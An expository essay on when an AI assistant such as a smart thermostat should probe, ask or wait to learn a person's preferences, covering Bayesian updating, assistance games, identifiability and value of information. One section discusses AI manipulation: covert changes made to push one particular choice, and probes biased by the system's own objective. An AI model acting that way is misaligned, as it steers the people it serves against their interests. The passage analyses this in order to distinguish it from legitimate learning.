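# When an AI system should change a person's surroundings to learn what they prefer

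## Watching, asking and changing a person's surroundings

An AI system that acts on someone's behalf needs to estimate what that person prefers. It can watch what the person does, ask them, or change something around them and see how they respond. A *probe* is a change to a person's surroundings made at least partly to see how they respond. Roboticists have programmed simulated cars to probe other drivers, and a system in a home could do the same with anything it can alter, such as the lighting or the temperature.

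Suppose a heating system is running in the flat of someone who has just moved in. It has no information yet on whether the occupant likes a warm room or a cool one, so it holds a middling temperature. If the system only watches and the occupant turns the thermostat up on the second evening, that is good evidence that they like warmth. If they never touch it, the evidence is weak, because they may be content, slightly cold but busy, or unaware that the dial works. The system could instead message the occupant to ask. This interrupts them and may bring an answer within minutes, but what they think they like may differ from what they would set on the dial. The system could also lower the temperature for a day. An occupant who likes warmth will probably turn it back up, and one who likes a cool room will probably leave it alone. That day may yield more evidence than a month at the middling temperature,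 but an occupant who likes warmth spends part of it cold.

### Beliefs and evidence

A *preference* is whatever leads a person to rank one outcome above another. A *reward function* represents this ranking by giving each outcome a number, and the system tries to infer these numbers. Since it cannot observe them, it works with a *belief*, which here means a set of probabilities, one for each preference the person might have. The belief before a piece of evidence is the prior, and the belief after it is the posterior. The system also needs a *response model*, an assumption about how likely a person with given preferences is to act in each possible way. One kind of evidence comes from a *query*, a question or set of options that the system openly presents to the person. Another comes from an *override*, an action by which the person cancels or corrects the system's setting, such as turning the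 thermostat back up.

Bayesian updating turns the prior into the posterior. For each preference the person might have, the system uses the response model to calculate how likely someone with that preference would be to take the observed action. It multiplies this likelihood by the prior probability of the preference, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Someone who likes warmth would very probably turn up the dial in a cold room, while someone who likes a cool room would hardly ever do so. Seeing the person turn it up therefore moves most of the probability to "warm". If both would have acted the same way, the belief does not change.

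Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, writes the rule as

$$b'(\theta_H) \propto b(\theta_H)\, P(u_H \mid x^0, u_R, \theta_H)$$

Here $\theta_H$ is the person's reward function, $b$ and $b'$ are the beliefs before and after updating, $x^0$ is the starting situation, and $u_H$ and $u_R$ are the actions the person and the robot took. In the model of the person's response, the probability of a course of action increases exponentially with the reward it brings them, so people mostly do what suits them but occasionally make mistakes.

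Active learning is possible because the likelihood of a person's behaviour depends partly on the robot's own action. A passive system updates on whatever behaviour it observes, while an active one chooses an action or question to which people with different preferences should react differently. In *Information Gathering Actions Over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) observed that much of the work on estimating people's goals and preferences was passive, and proposed robots that plan actions to "probe the user". In their example, an autonomous car nudges towards another driver's lane. Dragan explains that an attentive driver should brake and a distracted one should carry on, so the car can use the reaction to tell them apart.

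Queries and probes are both active. An override can arrive either way, and it can be nearly as useful as an answer. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built a language-model assistant that compares asking a clarifying question with acting first and letting the user correct the result. When users could correct it with little effort, the assistant's calculation often favoured acting first. A language model simulated the users in these trials, so the finding concerns the logic of the choice more than how patient real people are with mistakes.

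### Probe, adjustment, query and manipulation

A home assistant might dim the living-room lamp at nine in the evening for any of four reasons, and someone watching only the lamp could not tell which. If the occupant has started a film and the assistant dims the lamp to reduce glare on the screen, the dimming is an ordinary adjustment, made only for its effect. If the assistant has no good estimate of how much light the occupant likes at that hour, and dims the lamp to find out whether they turn it up again, the dimming is a probe. If it dims the lamp while asking aloud whether the occupant prefers this or the earlier setting, the dimming is part of a query, because the occupant knows that there is a question and what the options are. If an electricity supplier has set the assistant to make the occupant drowsy, so that they give up on the film and switch everything off, the dimming is manipulation.

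Adjustments can be hard to tell from probes because they also produce evidence. An assistant that dims the lamp against glare can still record that the occupant turned it back up. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, call this "accidental" learning and contrast it with active probing. One way to separate the two is to imagine that the assistant will get no data for the rest of the evening. If it would dim the lamp anyway, the dimming is an adjustment. If it would dim the lamp less, or for a shorter time, the excess is a probe. For some systems, an engineer can run this test. The car that Dragan describes chooses its movements based on the reward it expects from driving plus a weight multiplied by the expected fall in its uncertainty about the other driver. Any nudging that disappears when the engineer sets the weight to zero was a probe.

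A probe differs from a query mainly in what the person knows, but there are intermediate cases. A heating system might tell the occupant that it will try a cooler setting on Tuesday and that they should turn it up if they dislike it. This is still a probe, since the evidence is what the occupant does in the cold room, but it is an open one. Openness affects the evidence as well as the ethics (whether the occupant must also agree is a question of consent). Dragan points out that people who know a robot is learning from them simplify and exaggerate, much as a gymnastics coach does when demonstrating a move. A response model that fits someone who doesn't know the system is learning may therefore lead to wrong conclusions about someone who does.

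Manipulation is harder to identify, partly because there is no agreed definition. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews the proposed definitions and finds that they depend on four factors: whether the system has an incentive to influence the person, whether it does so intentionally, whether the person is unaware of it, and whether harm results. One definition it quotes, from Susser and coauthors, requires influence that is intentional and covert and that exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. A secret probe is already intentional and covert. It also changes what the person does, at least briefly, because it is meant to get a reaction.

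The difference must be that a probe works whether the occupant turns the lamp up or leaves it alone, because either response is informative, while the supplier's dimming works only if the occupant switches off. So a change meant to bring about one particular choice, or to alter what the person wants, is manipulation even if the system also learns something from it. Whether a probe is manipulative therefore depends on the system's other incentives. If a heating system scores better on its own objective when it concludes that people like cool rooms, it has a reason to choose probes that favour that conclusion, and such a probe is no longer just a way to learn what the occupant prefers.

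Secrecy is a poor substitute for this test. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, accept that more covertness will on average mean more manipulation, but give the guilt trip as a counterexample, because it is manipulative even though the target can see what is happening. Conversely, a good heating system makes dozens of adjustments that nobody notices without manipulating anyone.

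It is hard to say what "purpose" means for a machine. Carroll and colleagues treat a system as intending a behaviour if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective, and they stress that this leaves open whether the system has a mind or moral status. The objective is written down in a planner like Dragan's, but researchers may have to infer it in a large neural network. *Manipulation and the AI Act (2025)* lists other places to look for purpose, including the designers' intentions, what the product is for and its foreseeable effects. These will usually be enough for a lamp or a thermostat.

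### The assistance game

A machine can have a reason to gather information about a person even if nobody programmed it to be curious. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard explanation, using a model that researchers now usually call an *assistance game*. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward at every step. The reward depends on a parameter $\theta$, which encodes what the person values. The person observes $\theta$ at the start, while the robot has only a prior over its possible values. Each sees what the other does. The robot is therefore trying to maximise a reward that it cannot yet compute, and anything that narrows down $\theta$ may help it do better.

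A small example from the paper shows how much this can matter. A person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is at first equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. Without any evidence, the robot's average estimate of $\theta$ is one half, so 90 items of one kind are worth 45 on average and the mixed batch is worth 50, which means the robot should make the mixed batch.

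If the robot watches first, it can use a response model in which the person makes two staples if $\theta$ is below one third, two paperclips if it is above two thirds, and one of each in between. If the person makes two staples, the average estimate of $\theta$ falls to one sixth, and 90 staples are worth 75. By symmetry, 90 paperclips are worth 75 if the person makes two paperclips. If the person makes one of each, the mixed batch is still best, at 50. The three cases are equally likely, so a robot that watches before acting can expect about 67, against 50 for one that does not. This gain comes entirely from making a better batch of supplies for the person, since the model includes no separate reward for learning.

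The person also has a reason to teach. At $\theta = 0.49$, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each item is worth 1.00, so someone working alone would make the staples. But a robot that sees two staples may go on to make 90 more, worth 45.9, when the mixed batch would have been worth 50. The person therefore does better to give up 0.02 and make one of each, which signals that the robot should make the mixed batch. Most of the 2016 paper, including its proofs and experiments, is about how people should demonstrate what they want. It discusses probing by the robot mainly through an example in which the robot tries to make coffee under guidance, even though the first results may be undrinkable.

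*Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist (2019)* describes software assistants that trained in a simple game with a partner who knew the goal, and both received the same reward. When an assistant was uncertain about an object, it moved into its partner's field of view and observed the response. Ten people unfamiliar with the research then played with the assistants and scored significantly higher than they did alone. This shows that information-seeking behaviour can emerge from a shared reward, though the game is much simpler than a person's home.

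Whether a system asks questions or probes depends largely on what it is trained to maximise. According to *AssistanceZero (2025)*, the usual way of training chat assistants on human ratings discourages clarifying questions, because it favours single replies that people rate highly. An assistance game rewards the eventual outcome, so a question or a probe can be worthwhile despite its immediate drawbacks.

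The 2016 model assumes that $\theta$, what the person values, never changes. The robot can be wrong about $\theta$ but cannot alter it, so the model leaves out preference influence. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games (2026)* instead lets the person's preference vary from one round to the next.

### Dual control

The idea that one action can both steer a system and test it is much older than assistance games. Feldbaum introduced it for automatic industrial controllers in *Dual control theory. I* (1960). In *On a class of dual control learning systems* (1964), he described controllers that combine "trial actions of a cognitive nature" with actions that bring the plant to the required state. Corva notes in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) that one can in principle find the best mixture by working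 backwards from the final step, but that the computation is generally intractable. Hu and Fisac applied dual control to uncertainty about people in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), using simulated traffic. They point out that an optimal controller probes only as much as improves its expected performance, so it needs no separate bonus for information.

Often a controller should probe very little. Bar-Shalom and Tse compared five control algorithms on seven versions of a two-step problem in which the controller does not know how strongly its input affects the system. In six versions, caution mattered more than probing, and ordinary control produced some accidental learning. In the remaining version, the controller's initial best guess was that its input had no effect. Four of the algorithms therefore chose a first input of zero, which revealed nothing about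 what a larger input would do, and their average cost was 24.1. The fifth, which has an explicit term for the value of probing, chose a substantial first input and had an average cost of 18.7. The best first input the researchers found by simulation gave 17.6. A heating system that holds a middling temperature because its belief about the occupant's preference is evenly balanced is in a similar position for as long as the occupant leaves the dial alone.

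## What watching alone cannot reveal

Before a heating system changes anything, it should check whether the behaviour it has already recorded could show what the occupant prefers. Often it could not, however long the record is. If the thermostat is set to 21.5 °C and the occupant never touches it all winter, they may be content, indifferent or unaware that the dial works, and another month of similar evenings would not show which.

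*Identifiability* is the question of whether the available observations could, in principle, single out one reward function. It comes up mainly in *inverse reinforcement learning*, the problem of inferring a person's reward function from their behavior. Researchers in this field describe a person's *environment* by the states the person can be in, the actions they can take, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A *policy* is a rule that gives the person's action in every state.

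### Why one habit fits many preferences

Suppose the room has three possible settings, 20, 21.5 and 23 °C, and the occupant can choose any of them each evening. Their reward function assigns a number to each setting, in that order. An occupant with rewards (0, 1, 0) likes only the middle setting. One with (0, 1, 1) merely dislikes a cool room, one with (1, 1, 0) merely dislikes a warm one, and one with (0, 0, 0) doesn't care. For all four, leaving the dial at 21.5 °C is at least as good as any other choice. The difference still affects what the system should do, because it could save energy at 20 °C without making someone who merely dislikes warm rooms worse off, but someone who likes only the middle setting would be worse off.

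Ng and Russell proved the general result in 2000, and Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it. In words, a policy is optimal for a reward function exactly when no departure from it, in any state, would increase the person's long-run reward. In symbols, a policy $\pi$ is optimal for $R$ if and only if

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

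Here $R$ lists the reward in each state, $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ contain the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action $a$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the person cares about later rewards, and $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ is the long-run value of each state. With three settings, the condition reduces to $R(21.5) \ge R(20)$ and $R(21.5) \ge R(23)$. A region of reward functions satisfies inequalities like these. It always includes zero reward everywhere, because a person with no preferences could choose any action.

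The occupant who doesn't know about the dial is a worse problem, because the theorem assumes that people know their options and choose the best one. An occupant who has never noticed the dial may have rewards (0, 0, 1). Those rewards violate the second inequality, so a system relying on the theorem would rule out the occupant's true preference. More data of the same kind cannot correct this, because the error is in the response model.

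### What a second environment adds

Amin and Singh separate two kinds of ambiguity. They call one *representational*, and no experiment removes it. Two reward functions produce the same optimal behaviour in every possible environment exactly when one is a stretched and shifted version of the other:

$$R \equiv R' \iff R' = \alpha R + c \ \text{ for some } \alpha > 0 \text{ and constant } c.$$

(0, 1, 0) and (5, 7, 5) describe the same occupant in different units. This ambiguity is harmless for a system that serves one person, but it would matter if the system had to trade one occupant's comfort against another's. Experiments also can't rule out complete indifference, since an indifferent person might happen to behave like anyone else.

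The other kind is *experimental* ambiguity, which the right environments can remove. If a fault left the occupant with only 20 and 23 °C to choose from, someone who merely dislikes cool rooms would pick 23 °C and someone who merely dislikes warm ones would pick 20 °C. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can arrange any environment at all can learn any non-constant reward function as precisely as they like. In symbols, with $d$ states and the rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the observer's estimate $\hat R$ satisfies

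$$\lVert R - \hat R \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon \quad \text{after } O(\log(d/\varepsilon)) \text{ environments,}$$

which means that no state's estimate is off by more than $\varepsilon$.

The proof is a procedure in which the observer first finds the best and worst states by offering choices between pairs. Suppose these are 21.5 and 20 °C, with values of 1 and 0. To find the value of 23 °C, the observer lets the occupant either keep 23 °C or take an even chance of the other two. If they keep it, its value is above 0.5, and the next gamble has a three-in-four chance of 21.5 °C. Each choice halves the remaining range, so ten of them fix the value to within about 0.001. Amin and Singh accept that nobody has this much control over a real environment, and they give another algorithm for choosing from a limited set of environments.

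Their theorem also assumes that people always choose optimally. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume instead that people choose better actions more often but not always. This should help the observer, since the frequencies carry information about how much better one action is than another. But Cao and colleagues prove that even exact frequencies are not enough in a single environment. Whatever long-run values one assigns to the states, there is exactly one reward function that produces both those values and the observed behaviour:

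$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, v(s') + v(s).$$

Here $f(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, $\pi(a \mid s)$ is how often the person takes that action, $\lambda$ measures how random their choices are, $T$ gives the probabilities of moving to each next state $s'$, and $v$ can be any function of the state. With three states and three actions, there are nine unknown rewards, but the action frequencies give only six independent numbers, which leaves three degrees of freedom.

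Watching a person in one environment doesn't show how much of an action's appeal comes from its immediate reward and how much from what it leads to. An occupant who turns the heating up at six may be cold, or may be warming the room for guests at eight. If the heating worked much faster, an occupant expecting guests could wait until nearly eight, while a cold one would still turn it up at six.

Cao and colleagues' second theorem makes this precise. If an observer knows how the same reward function plays out in two sufficiently different environments, at most one reward function fits both, apart from an added constant. The environments may differ in their dynamics ($T$ and $\tilde T$) or in the discount factor ($\gamma$ and $\tilde\gamma$). They are different enough if the equation

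$$w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde T(s' \mid s,a)\, \tilde w(s') \quad \text{for all } s, a$$

holds only when $w$ or $\tilde w$ is constant. The only remaining ambiguity is then between $f$ and $f + c$. The scale is no longer ambiguous because the observer knows $\lambda$, so the randomness in the person's choices supplies a unit.

In a simulation with ten states and five actions, Cao and colleagues fitted rewards to the behaviour of an agent with a discount factor of 0.95. The fitted rewards reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly but were wrong. When they added the behaviour of a second agent with the same rewards but a discount factor of 0.25, the errors in the fitted rewards fell to about a tenth of their previous size.

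Nobody can set an occupant's discount factor, so in a home the second environment must have different dynamics. The difference must be clear, because small errors in the estimated frequencies become large errors in the reward when the two environments are nearly alike. This result also assumes exponential discounting, in which each extra step of delay reduces a reward by the same proportion. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that all the earlier results it reviews, including this one, depend on that assumption.

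An assistance game has the same problem, even though the person in it has a reason to teach. Amin, Jiang and Singh point out in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered only a single environment, which leaves the ambiguity in place.

### Learning from the response to an incentive

Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, describe a way to create the missing variation without asking any questions. An interested party wants someone to follow a particular policy and can attach limited payments to states. The party guesses the person's reward function, offers payments that would produce the desired policy if the guess were right, and watches what the person does. If the person does something else, the party discards every reward function that the new behaviour contradicts, including the guess.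 It tests each reward function using Ng and Russell's inequality with $R + \Delta$ in place of $R$, where $\Delta$ is the payment in each state.

For example, suppose an energy supplier wants the occupant to choose 20 °C and can pay up to 150 pence an evening. Let $x$ be how much more the occupant values an evening at 21.5 °C than one at 20 °C, in pence. The occupant chose 21.5 °C without any payment, so $x$ is at least 0. The supplier guesses that $x$ is 60 and offers 61 pence, adding a penny to avoid a tie. The occupant stays at 21.5 °C, so $R(21.5) \ge R(20) + 61$, and the supplier discards every value of $x$ below 61, including its guess. If it next guesses 100 and offers 101, and the occupant turns the dial down, the supplier stops, still knowing only that $x$ lies between 61 and 101.

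Zhang and Parkes prove that the process always ends after finitely many rounds, either with payments that work or with the conclusion that no permitted payments would. The party looks only for payments that make the person prefer the target policy by some margin $\varepsilon$, so a failed offer rules out a block of reward functions around the guess. The number of rounds is therefore at most the number of blocks with sides of length $\delta = \varepsilon(1-\gamma)/(2\gamma)$ needed to cover the initial region.

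The proof assumes that the person's preferences stay fixed, that payments simply add to their reward, and that they respond to the current offer without thinking about later ones. An occupant who realises that refusing 61 pence leads to an offer of 101 pence will refuse. Zhang and Parkes accept that some of these conditions are hard to meet, but argue that mild violations do little damage.

The supplier in this example also pursues its own goal and stops learning once it reaches that goal. A system that serves the occupant could keep the elimination step and drop the target. *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent* (Zhang, Chen and Parkes) extends the method to changes other than payments, such as rearranging a website or altering the lighting around a robot. In this version, the goal can include the benefit to the person whose environment changes.

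### When ordinary life supplies the variation

The identifiability theorems don't require the observer to create the second environment. A cold snap that the boiler can't keep up with, a week of working from home or a window left open all change the occupant's situation without anyone experimenting on them. Amin and Singh's simulations suggest that unplanned variety can reveal a lot. Their simulated agent moved around a grid of 100 squares, with rewards of up to 10, and the observer could rearrange the walls. With a single maze, the largest error in estimating a square's reward averaged more than 5, even with the best method they tried. The largest error was about 1 after 25 random mazes and about 0.3 after 25 deliberately chosen ones.

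The theorems assume the same reward function in both environments, which may not hold for a heating system. Someone who turns the heating up in January may be ill or wearing thinner clothes, and the system could mistake this for a lasting preference. A good thermostat also counteracts changes in the weather. If it holds the room at 21.5 °C through frost and thaw, it removes much of the variation that would have been informative. If it lets the temperature drift in order to learn, it is probing the person's preferences rather than only watching.

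The best case for leaving people alone is in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017). In a contextual bandit, a decision-maker sees some facts about each case (the context), chooses one of several options and learns only how well that option turned out. Textbook methods sometimes choose an option that looks worse to learn about it, while a *greedy* algorithm always chooses the option with the best current estimate.

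Bastani and colleagues measure performance by *regret*, the total reward lost compared with someone who knew the right choices from the start. They prove that with two options and sufficiently varied contexts, the regret of a greedy algorithm after $T$ decisions is at most $C \log T$ for some constant $C$. No algorithm can achieve a better rate of growth. The proof assumes that rewards depend linearly on the context, that contexts are independent draws from one distribution, and that near-ties between the options are not too common. The key condition, which they call *covariate diversity*, is that for some $\lambda_0 > 0$ and every vector $u$,

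$$\lambda_{\min}\!\left(\mathbb{E}\left[X X^\top \mathbf{1}\{X^\top u \ge 0\}\right]\right) \ge \lambda_0.$$

Here $X$ is the context, and $u$ can be read as the difference between the two options' estimated coefficients, so the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ selects the cases in which the greedy algorithm chooses a given option. The smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\min}$, is zero if those cases fail to vary in some direction. So whatever the algorithm's current estimates are, the cases that arrive by chance must continue to include a varied set in which each option looks best.

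Suppose a system chooses between 20 and 23 °C, and the better setting depends only on how far the outdoor temperature and the occupant's activity are from their averages. As these vary, the system's best guess switches between the two settings, so it tries both without deliberately experimenting. But the system most needs to learn any steady preference for warmth, and that preference adds a constant term to the model. Bastani and colleagues note that a constant term violates the condition under which a system can learn this way. A system that starts out underrating 23 °C may then never choose it and never discover the mistake. The system also has less information than a bandit algorithm, because it sees the occupant's overrides but not their comfort.

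The simulations show the same divide. In 1,000 artificial problems with diverse contexts, the greedy algorithm had the lowest regret. When the researchers added a constant term, it did very badly on average but still succeeded in many runs. They therefore propose *Greedy-First*, which begins greedily and starts exploring only if the data on some option become too sparse or too uniform. With the constant term, Greedy-First switched to exploring in 69 of 1,000 runs in one version of the test and 139 in another.

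Avoiding exploration can also look successful while failing a minority. When tested on real records of patients taking the blood thinner warfarin, the greedy algorithm never assigned anyone a high dose, yet it made the fewest mistakes overall because few patients needed one. Bastani and colleagues caution that it would have done poorly if mistakes on patients who needed high doses had counted for more.

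### A test before probing

A heating system can check whether it needs a probe in four steps.

1. List the preferences that still fit the record and the setting the system would choose under each. If the setting is always the same, there is no need to learn more.
2. Take two preferences that call for different settings and use the response model to predict what each would have led the occupant to do on the recorded evenings. If the predictions differ, the record already contains evidence, and the system only needs to update its belief.
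3. If they agree, repeat the comparison for the conditions that the coming weeks will probably bring. If the predictions differ there, the system can wait, provided that waiting does not cost too much.
4. If they still agree, look for a change that would separate them. If there is one, a probe could reveal something that watching cannot, though a question might do so too. If there is none, changing the temperature is pointless.

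Suppose the occupant who never touches the dial knows how it works. The system is trying to save energy, so it matters whether their rewards are (0, 1, 0) or (1, 1, 0). Watching can't settle this, because the thermostat will hold 21.5 °C whatever the weather, and the occupant would leave the dial alone at that temperature in either case. At 20 °C, an occupant with the first set of rewards would turn the heating back up, while one with the second would have no reason to. If the occupant has never noticed the dial, they would leave it alone at 20 °C under either set of rewards, so the system should tell them about the dial before it changes anything.

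## Deciding whether to wait, ask or make a change

A probe may not be worth making even if it could show which of two preferences the occupant has. The occupant has to live through it, and what the system learns may come too late to help or may not change what it does. Asking has drawbacks too, and so does waiting, because the system keeps choosing temperatures before it has learned which one the occupant wants. To compare the three options, the system needs to quantify what it would gain from learning more.

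### Value of information

The *value of information* is the expected value of the best action after the evidence arrives, minus the value of the best action now. Howard gave the idea its standard form in *Information Value Theory* (1966). If $U(a)$ is how good action $a$ turns out to be for the person, and $o$ is what the system might observe, then

$$\text{VoI} = \sum_o P(o)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid o] \;-\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)].$$

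In the first term, the system sees $o$ and then picks the best action for that case. In the second, it has to pick the same action for all cases. The formula leaves out the downsides of getting the evidence, so the system should seek evidence only if its value outweighs them.

Useful information can cost more than it is worth. *The Economic Value of Analysis and Computation* (Matheson, 1968) describes a company that bids for a contract without knowing what the work will cost. With its current knowledge, its best bid brings an expected profit of $281,250. Knowing its exact costs would raise that to $291,667, a gain of $10,417, but the company could only learn them by building a prototype for $20,000. The best option Matheson considers is a rough estimate from three simulated samples, which costs $1,450 and raises the expected profit to $283,520.

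The definition gets more complicated when attitudes to risk matter. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes the expected increase in utility from the buying price, which is the most one should pay for the information. It advises against using the expected increase in utility to compare information across decisions. The two measures agree in the heating example below, because the system counts every benefit and drawback in the same units of discomfort and minimises the expected total.

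### Why free information cannot hurt

Free information can't make an ideal decision maker worse off on average. Suppose $a^*$ is the best action now. Whatever the decision maker then observes, they can still choose $a^*$, so the best action given that observation must be at least as good. Averaging over the possible observations gives

$$\sum_o P(o)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid o] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)].$$

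The left side is strictly larger if some possible observation would make a different action better. Ramsey proved this result in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), a note published sixty years after his death. Philosophers usually call it Good's theorem, after I. J. Good's 1967 proof.

Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* spells out what the theorem requires. The observation must be "free", meaning that the decision maker gives up nothing to make it, including time and other opportunities. Making it may change only what the decision maker believes, not anything that determines how well the available actions turn out.

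The decision maker must also handle the evidence perfectly. Ahmed and Salow imagine someone glancing at an unmarked clock face with a single hand, which can point in any of 60 directions. The person can tell the hand's position only to within one either side. For 60 cents they can bet that the position is odd, or that it is even, and a winning bet pays a dollar. If the hand is at 53, then after the glance 52, 53 and 54 are still possible. Two of these are even, so the person bets on even and loses. This happens at every position, so they would do better not to look. They can't correct for it because they don't know which three positions the glance has left possible. Ahmed and Salow accept that this account of perception is disputed. *Can free evidence be bad?* describes another exception, in which the decision maker has a range of probabilities instead of a single one.

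Neither exception matters much for a thermostat, which records exactly when someone turns the dial. A wrong response model is a more serious risk. A probe also breaks the theorem's conditions, because the occupant may spend a day in a room they dislike, and because it could affect how well later settings work, for example if a cool week gets the occupant used to cool rooms. So the system can't justify a probe just because it would learn something, and has to weigh the benefit against these drawbacks.

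### What a cool day is worth

Suppose the occupant's ideal temperature is either 23 °C (the warm type) or 20 °C (the cool type), and the system assigns equal probability to each. A day's discomfort is the square of the difference between the room temperature and the ideal. At 21.5 °C, the room is 1.5 degrees from either type's ideal, so the discomfort is 2.25 per day.

With squared costs, the best setting is the average of the possible ideals, weighted by their probabilities, and the expected cost at that setting is the variance. Howard (1970), in *Decision Analysis*, derives this from a game in which a player guesses what fraction of a coin's tosses will be heads and loses a sum proportional to the square of the error. If $p$ is the probability that the occupant is the warm type, then

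$$\text{best setting} = 20 + 3p, \qquad \text{expected daily discomfort} = 9p(1-p).$$

At $p = 0.5$ this gives a temperature of 21.5 °C and an expected discomfort of 2.25 a day. If the system knew the occupant's type, there would be no discomfort, so evidence can reduce expected discomfort by at most 2.25 a day.

Now suppose the system holds the room at 20 °C for a day. The warm type would suffer 9 units of discomfort and the cool type none, so the expected cost is 4.5, which is 2.25 more than staying at 21.5 °C. In the response model, the warm type turns the heating up with probability 0.8 and the cool type with probability 0.1. By Bayes' rule,

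$$P(\text{warm}\mid\text{override}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 0.89, \qquad P(\text{warm}\mid\text{silence}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.9} \approx 0.18.$$

After an override, the best setting is 22.7 °C and the expected discomfort is 0.89 a day. After silence, the best setting is 20.5 °C and the expected discomfort is 1.34 a day. The probability of an override is 0.45, so the average expected discomfort is about 1.14 a day, 1.11 less than before.

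If $n$ days remain after today, the expected total discomfort is

$$\text{stay: } 2.25(n+1), \qquad \text{probe: } 4.5 + 1.136\,n.$$

Dividing the extra 2.25 by the daily saving of 1.114 gives 2.02, so the probe is worthwhile only if at least three days remain.

This simple model understates the case for probing because it counts a full day at 20 °C even if the occupant turns the heating up at noon, and it leaves out what the system could learn from the temperature they choose. On the other hand, it assumes that the system will learn nothing unless it probes, which becomes less plausible the longer the occupant stays.

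Squaring the distance from the ideal temperature also makes a big difference. If discomfort were equal to the distance itself, a day at 20 °C would cause 3 units of discomfort for the warm type and none for the cool type, or 1.5 on average. A day at 21.5 °C would also average 1.5. The probe would then add no expected discomfort, and it would be worthwhile with a single day remaining. So before relying on a figure like three days, a designer would need to know whether one very uncomfortable day is worse than two mildly uncomfortable ones.

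Whether a probe is worthwhile also depends on the system's starting belief. If it gave the warm type a probability of 0.8, it would set the room to 22.4 °C and expect a discomfort of 1.44 a day. A day at 20 °C would raise that day's expected discomfort to 7.2, and the evidence would lower it by only 0.50 a day afterwards. The same probe would reduce total expected discomfort only if at least twelve days remained after it.

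### Asking instead

Suppose a question costs the occupant 0.5 units, for the interruption, and brings an answer straight away. If the answer is right with probability $q$, whichever type the occupant is, the expected discomfort falls to $9q(1-q)$ a day, starting today. The total is

$$\text{ask: } 0.5 + 9q(1-q)(n+1).$$

An answer that is right 90% of the time reduces daily discomfort to 0.81, while one that is right 60% of the time reduces it only to 2.16. The table gives the expected total discomfort for each option.

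| Days remaining after today | Stay at 21.5 °C | Probe at 20 °C | Ask, 90% right | Ask, 60% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.50 | 5.64 | 2.12 | 4.82 |
| 2 | 6.75 | 6.77 | 2.93 | 6.98 |
| 3 | 9.00 | 7.91 | 3.74 | 9.14 |
| 7 | 18.00 | 12.45 | 6.98 | 17.78 |
| 30 | 69.75 | 38.59 | 25.61 | 67.46 |

If answers are right 90% of the time, asking is the best option however long the occupant stays. If they are right only 60% of the time, the system should leave the temperature at 21.5 °C when one or two days remain and probe when three or more do.

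The system can also work out how reliable the occupant's answers must be for asking to beat probing. With a week remaining, they must be right more than about 79% of the time. For a very long stay, the threshold rises to about 85%, because the day spent probing matters less. The occupant's response to the probe points to the right type 85% of the time on average (80% for the warm type and 90% for the cool type), so over a long stay the better choice is whichever source of evidence is more accurate.

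### Waiting for a cold day

The system might also get the same evidence by waiting. Suppose the forecast is for a day so cold that the boiler can't keep the room above 20 °C. The room will be that cool whatever the system does now, so watching how the occupant responds adds no discomfort.

Probing today adds 2.25, but the system learns sooner. If $w$ ordinary days would pass between today and the cold day, the earlier knowledge saves 1.114 on each of them. Probing is therefore better only if

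$$1.114\,w > 2.25, \quad\text{that is, } w > 2.02.$$

Waiting up to about two days is at least as good as probing. If the system knows only that each coming day has a one-in-three chance of being cold enough, it can expect two ordinary days to pass first, so waiting and probing are again about equal. These figures assume that the system stops learning after one cold day. A system that probes today and also watches the cold day would have more evidence, which could make probing the better choice if the occupant is staying for months.

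### An assistant that makes the comparison

The language-model assistant from Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, which weighs asking against acting first, makes this kind of comparison. They published it in September 2026 under the name REVOIR, short for Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning. A language model first suggests several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. These scores, rescaled to add up to one, serve as the belief. The assistant then thinks of possible questions. For each one, it simulates the answer the user would give under each hypothesis, updates the belief, and estimates how well it could then carry out the request. It asks the best question only if

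$$\mathbb{E}\left[V_{\text{act}}(\text{after the answer})\right] - C(\text{question}) - C(\text{answer}) \;>\; V_{\text{act}}(\text{now}).$$

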